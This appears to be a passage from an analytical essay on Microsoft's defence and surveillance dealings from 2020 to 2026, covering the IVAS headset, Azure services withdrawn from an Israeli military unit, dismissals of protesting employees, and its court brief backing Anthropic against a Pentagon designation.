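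A week after his announcement, Smith would not extend the promise to federal law enforcement, FedScoop reported. He remarked that there was "a lot more than law enforcement" in the federal government. The ACLU had obtained emails showing that Microsoft tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration between 2017 and 2018. The agency had tested the product but not bought it by November 2018. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI customers still forbids facial recognition by or for state and local police departments in the United States, but the ban doesn't mention federal agencies.

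Microsoft did not apply this limit to the Army. *Microsoft wins $22 billion deal making headsets for U.S. Army* (Fortune, 2021) reported that Smith told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2021, eight months after the announcement about the police, that the soldiers' headset could integrate facial recognition to give them "real-time analytics" on remote battlefields. Nadella's principle, as he stated it in Barcelona, makes no exception for national defence, although someone could argue that defence is a special case that justifies treating the Army and the police differently.

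Smith offered a test for principles like this one in an interview with the consulting firm BCG. The recording is undated, but the interviewer describes the Business Roundtable's statement on corporate purpose as recent. The Roundtable, an association of chief executives, published that statement in August 2019. Asked whether Microsoft had principles about where and how it sold its products, Smith talked about mass surveillance, discrimination, and processes for spotting problematic deals. He said that a company that claims to be principled but never turns down a deal shows that "the only principle you're really committed to is doing every deal you can".

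He was not talking about the military, and Microsoft as a whole passes his test because it had turned down the Californian police. Its policy towards the US armed forces fails, because Smith had promised them everything the company made. Nadella could fairly object that some principles require never refusing, such as the rule that English barristers are supposed to take any case within their competence, however much they dislike the client. But people respect that rule largely because it makes barristers accept work they would rather avoid, and Microsoft had competed hard for the Army's work.

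## How the position was applied from 2020 to 2026

In February 2021, two years after the protest, Smith (2021) restated most of the October policy but left out the transfer offer in *Strengthening the Role of Digital Technology in Defending the Nation*, his written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said Microsoft would give the armed forces "the best technology we create" and use its voice to promote ethical AI. When the company explains this to its staff, he wrote, "almost uniformly our employees do not object. They applaud. Literally."

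Smith had some grounds for this, since only about one employee in 500 had signed the February letter. But applause at a company meeting is poor evidence of what the quiet employees think. He also described the IVAS team as "all-volunteer". If that was accurate, nobody had to work on the Army's version of the headset, which answers part of the 2019 complaint but doesn't help the engineers who had built HoloLens before the Army wanted it.

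Smith's advice to the senators made that second group larger. He argued that modern defence technology is usually more like the jeep, which carmakers adapted from civilian parts, than the jet engine, which engineers invented for war. He wanted the Pentagon to adapt commercial products faster, and gave IVAS as an example. But if military equipment increasingly starts out as ordinary products, an engineer who wants to avoid military work has fewer places in the company to move to. Although the Army had ordered the headset to increase lethality, Smith illustrated its use with a hostage rescue, a highly sympathetic example. Soldiers would plan the rescue with a digital copy of the building, train in a physical mock-up, and then use facial recognition during the raid to pick out the hostages.

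### What became of the headset

The next month the Army moved IVAS from prototypes to production, under an agreement worth up to $22 billion. Soldiers who tested the headset complained about its weight and shape, and some felt sick while wearing it, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Microsoft then built a new version, IVAS 1.2. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage* reports that it did only slightly better than the first version and that evaluators still considered it technically immature.

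In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Army to let it transfer the contract to Anduril, a defence company founded by Palmer Luckey, the developer of the Oculus virtual reality headset. The Army agreed in April and cancelled a test planned for that month. The Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. Nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage, though some later prototypes have served as stand-ins during trials of the replacement.

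That replacement is called Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril, Rivet and Elbit Systems of America are building competing prototypes. In August 2026 Anduril told DefenseScoop that it would deliver 170 redesigned headsets, with testing due to start in early 2027. The Army might choose a design for production in the 2028 fiscal year.

Employee objections do not appear to have played any part in the handover to Anduril. DOT&E does not mention them, the handover came six years after the letter, and soldiers had found the known problems by wearing the headset. Microsoft did not give up the work on principle either. It stopped making the combat equipment but kept a commercial interest in it. Under the deal, Azure became the preferred cloud for computing related to IVAS and to Anduril's AI, according to The Verge Today's *Microsoft hololens ivas army anduril take over*.

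In *Anduril takes over as IVAS prime contractor*, Munoz quotes a joint statement in which Microsoft and Anduril listed "personnel" among the things Microsoft would transfer, along with intellectual property and facilities. In 2018 Smith had offered to help employees move away from projects they disliked, but under the handover staff would move with the project to a company whose main business is weapons.

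### The services Microsoft withdrew from Israel

By 2025 employees were protesting the Israeli army's use of Azure. That May, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines.

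On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, the system reportedly captured millions of calls a day, and leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though not all of it necessarily belonged to the unit. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

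On 25 September, before the firm had finished, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. He said the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The investigators had worked from Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, and had not opened the customer's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Smith applied the rule that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", which he said Microsoft had followed in every country for more than two decades.

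Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without reading a customer's data. His thanks show how little the company can detect by itself. IHRB, a research institute on business and human rights, suggests another reason why the first review had found nothing. Its *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* concludes that the people "who knew most told the least". Some staff in Israel apparently understood the military purpose of the data, and executives had to consider whether those employees had concealed it when questioned.

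The decision was narrow, and Smith said that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. He did not name the unit. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage" to the army's operational capabilities. Microsoft published its final report on the matter, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. The ministry was still buying software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Microsoft also noted press reports that the ministry had planned to move the disputed data to a competitor's cloud.

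In 2018 Smith warned that a company achieves little by refusing business that its competitors will accept. The Israeli case seems to have proved him right, but Microsoft acted anyway. It evidently thought its own part in the surveillance mattered even if the surveillance continued. The HoloLens protesters had made a similar argument about the Army's headset.

### "We decide what products and services to offer"

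Smith opened his explanation to employees in September by saying that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". Nadella had said in Barcelona in 2019 that supplying an army was not a matter for "arbitrary action by a single company".

The two statements are compatible if Nadella was objecting mainly to "arbitrary" action. Microsoft says its published terms of use bind the Israeli ministry like any other customer. A company that enforces a rule the customer accepted in advance is not acting arbitrarily or overruling an electorate. On this reading, Nadella objected to employees' demand for an exception for one contract, while Smith enforced terms that apply to every customer.

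But with this defence Microsoft conceded a lot to the February letter, because it was now relying on an acceptable use policy to limit what a democracy's military could do. It disagreed with the protesters only about what the rule should be.

The statements conflict if Nadella meant literally that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions "that we have elected in democracies". Israel's defence ministry answers to an elected government, yet Microsoft judged the ministry's conduct and withdrew a service without waiting for an Israeli court or parliament to object. Smith's reason also applies far beyond surveillance, since if Microsoft decides what to offer, it was free to turn down IVAS.

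The compatible reading better describes what Microsoft did, because the company had a rule and evidence of a breach. But Smith's justification conflicts with Nadella's 2019 argument. Smith could have cited only the terms of use, but he began with the company's freedom to choose, which Nadella had played down. Nadella's later version of the argument, which concerned only the United States, would avoid the conflict, but it would give the American military more deference than the armies of other democracies.

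Microsoft's descriptions of its terms leave some doubt about which rules it would enforce against an army. In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft said customers may not use its cloud and AI services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". No army at war could comply with a literal reading of that rule, and Microsoft almost certainly did not mean it literally, since it was selling to several armies. The June 2026 report described the same terms but omitted that sentence, and gave mass surveillance of civilians as its example of a forbidden use. Microsoft has publicly enforced the surveillance rule against a military customer, but the employees who protested in 2019 were worried about harm.

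In February 2026 The Guardian reported that ICE, the US immigration agency at the centre of the 2018 protest, had more than tripled the data it kept on Azure in six months. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's ties with ICE come under fire* puts the total at 1,400 terabytes. Microsoft replied that its terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that it did "not believe ICE is engaged in such activity", according to MyJoyOnline. It called on Congress, the executive branch and the courts to draw "clear legal lines" for law enforcement's use of new technology.

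Microsoft thus accepted that the rule covered a US agency but did not find a breach. It may have been right, although it did not explain in the quoted statement how it had checked, and it had given similar reassurances about Israel in May 2025. Its appeal to Congress also resembles Smith's position in 2018.

### Dismissals after the protests of 2025

Employees had more influence on the Israeli decision than on IVAS. Microsoft said their complaints helped prompt the first review, although Smith credited the press with the evidence that changed the outcome. The company also fired several of the most vocal critics among them.

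Much of the pressure came from No Azure for Apartheid, a worker-led group that wanted Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In May 2025 Microsoft dismissed Joe Lopez, an engineer who had interrupted Nadella's speech at Build, its conference for software developers. In late August protesters occupied Smith's office at the Redmond headquarters. Within days the company dismissed two employees who had taken part in the occupation and two who had taken part in protest encampments on the campus. Microsoft cited serious breaches of its policies and said the demonstrations had created safety concerns.

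The protesters described the events differently. Anna Hattle, one of the two employees dismissed over the occupation, said Microsoft was still supplying Israel's war while misleading its own workers about it. By late September the company's critics included Hossam Nasr. Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* describes him as one of more than a dozen employees "fired or arrested" after protests over Gaza. That figure combines firings and arrests, so it is not a count of dismissals.

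The February 2019 protesters signed a letter and talked to reporters, and no dismissal over it appears to have become public. Lopez, by contrast, disrupted a speech, and the August group took over an executive's office, which few employers would tolerate whatever the cause. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence that Microsoft had become less willing to tolerate petitions. They also don't show whether the protesters were right about Azure, and four weeks after the occupation Smith confirmed part of their complaint.

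Microsoft then added a section called "Trusted Technology Review" to its internal reporting site, where employees can report practices that may break its policies on developing or deploying technology. They can report anonymously, and Microsoft's rule against retaliation applies. In the June 2026 report, the company also promised better guidance on acceptable uses and stronger human rights checks before it signs contracts related to national security.

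This would have helped an engineer in Israel who knew what Unit 8200 was storing, but it would have done little for a HoloLens engineer in 2019, who would have had no breach to report because the IVAS contract followed company policy. Microsoft also runs the process itself, whereas the February letter had demanded an independent board with enforcement powers. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a milder proposal asking the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

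### The brief in support of Anthropic

Early in 2026 Microsoft supported Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, in court after Anthropic put limits on military use of its technology. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted it available for "all lawful uses". When talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened to force other contractors to remove Claude from products they sold to the military. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

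The next day Microsoft asked the federal court in San Francisco to suspend the designation temporarily. Its lawyers described the company in nearly the same words as Smith's October post, saying it had long believed in a strong defence and wanted the people who provide it to have "the Nation's best technology, including from Microsoft". They also told the court that American AI should not "conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control", something Smith had not written in 2018.

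GeekWire described Microsoft's brief as siding with Anthropic on both disputed points, but the brief's second limit is much weaker than Anthropic's. It would allow a fully autonomous drone to select and kill people without human approval in a war that humans had already started, which Anthropic's terms would have ruled out. The first limit covers only domestic surveillance, so it is narrower than the rule Smith had applied to Israel, which protects civilians everywhere.

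Microsoft's argument was mostly about money and disruption. It had built Claude into products it sold to the Pentagon and would have to find, remove and replace it at once, although the Pentagon had given itself six months. Microsoft's lawyers called the designation an "unprecedented" response to a contract dispute and warned that other companies might avoid government work if they faced the same risk. Four months earlier, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $30 billion on Azure.

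None of this makes the two limits insincere. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ai is the new electricity but beware of the North-South divide* reports that, a few days before the filing, Smith told journalists it was essential to ask where AI should not be used, especially by the military. In 2018 he had promised the armed forces all of Microsoft's technology, "Full stop." But the commercial interest makes it hard to know whether Microsoft would have gone to court over the principle alone. Microsoft did not ask the judge to decide whether Anthropic's conditions were right.

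Nadella's 2019 argument, applied strictly, would have favoured the Pentagon, since an unelected company was withholding technology from an elected administration over two possible uses it disliked. Microsoft avoided this problem by treating the matter as a commercial disagreement that "reasoned discussion" could resolve, and by saying that the government already accepted limits on both uses.

The brief is also the best evidence so far for Smith's old claim that a supplier can influence the debate from inside. One of the government's largest contractors publicly opposed the Pentagon, and its account of the practical damage carried weight because it held the contracts. But 37 engineers and researchers from OpenAI and Google filed their own brief for Anthropic, so taking part did not require being a defence supplier or even a company.

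The court suspended the designation on 26 March, and the judge ruled it unlawful in August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The rulings concern how the government may treat Anthropic and do not establish which limits Microsoft's contracts contain.

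### "Lawful operational use"

On 1 May 2026, seven weeks after the brief, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The announcement mentions no ban on surveillance or autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

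Neither side has published the text of this agreement, which determines whether Microsoft's two limits bind the military. The brief doesn't bind anyone, because in it Microsoft only told a judge what it believed. The company's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but a negotiated contract can replace them. Microsoft declined to comment on the deal to Bloomberg, whose report ThePrint ran as *Tech firms including Microsoft & Amazon hand Pentagon more control over AI* (2026).

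Other companies' agreements show that Microsoft's could have either included separate limits on use or left them out. Nvidia, the chipmaker, agreed not to impose any usage policy stricter than American law, a person familiar with its terms told Bloomberg. OpenAI has written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon's general policy makes separate limits less likely for Microsoft. In January its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the appeals court's opinion.

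Microsoft could argue that it doesn't need a special clause. It told the court in March that its position on surveillance and war was "consistent with the law", and if the law already forbids both uses, so does an agreement limited to lawful use. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves the military and its lawyers to decide initially what is lawful, and the protection would shrink if Congress or the courts changed the law. Anthropic had wanted its own contractual limits so that it would not have to rely on the military's interpretation or on the law staying the same.

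Even a written limit would be hard to enforce. In the Israeli case, Microsoft learned what was happening from journalists with inside sources, then found traces of it in its own business records. On a classified American network, far fewer people could legally talk to reporters, and Microsoft might not have comparable records. Microsoft could switch off a cloud service, unlike a headset already issued to a soldier, but only if it learned that the customer had broken its terms.

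Neither Nadella nor Smith seems to have explained publicly how the two limits apply to the classified agreement. In July 2026 Smith criticized American AI rules in general. The Next Web's *The US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026) quotes him as saying, "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules." He was talking about businesses' ability to plan, not about war. But in 2018 he had asked employees to trust elected institutions to write the rules for military AI, and by his own account those institutions had not yet written complete rules for any kind of AI.
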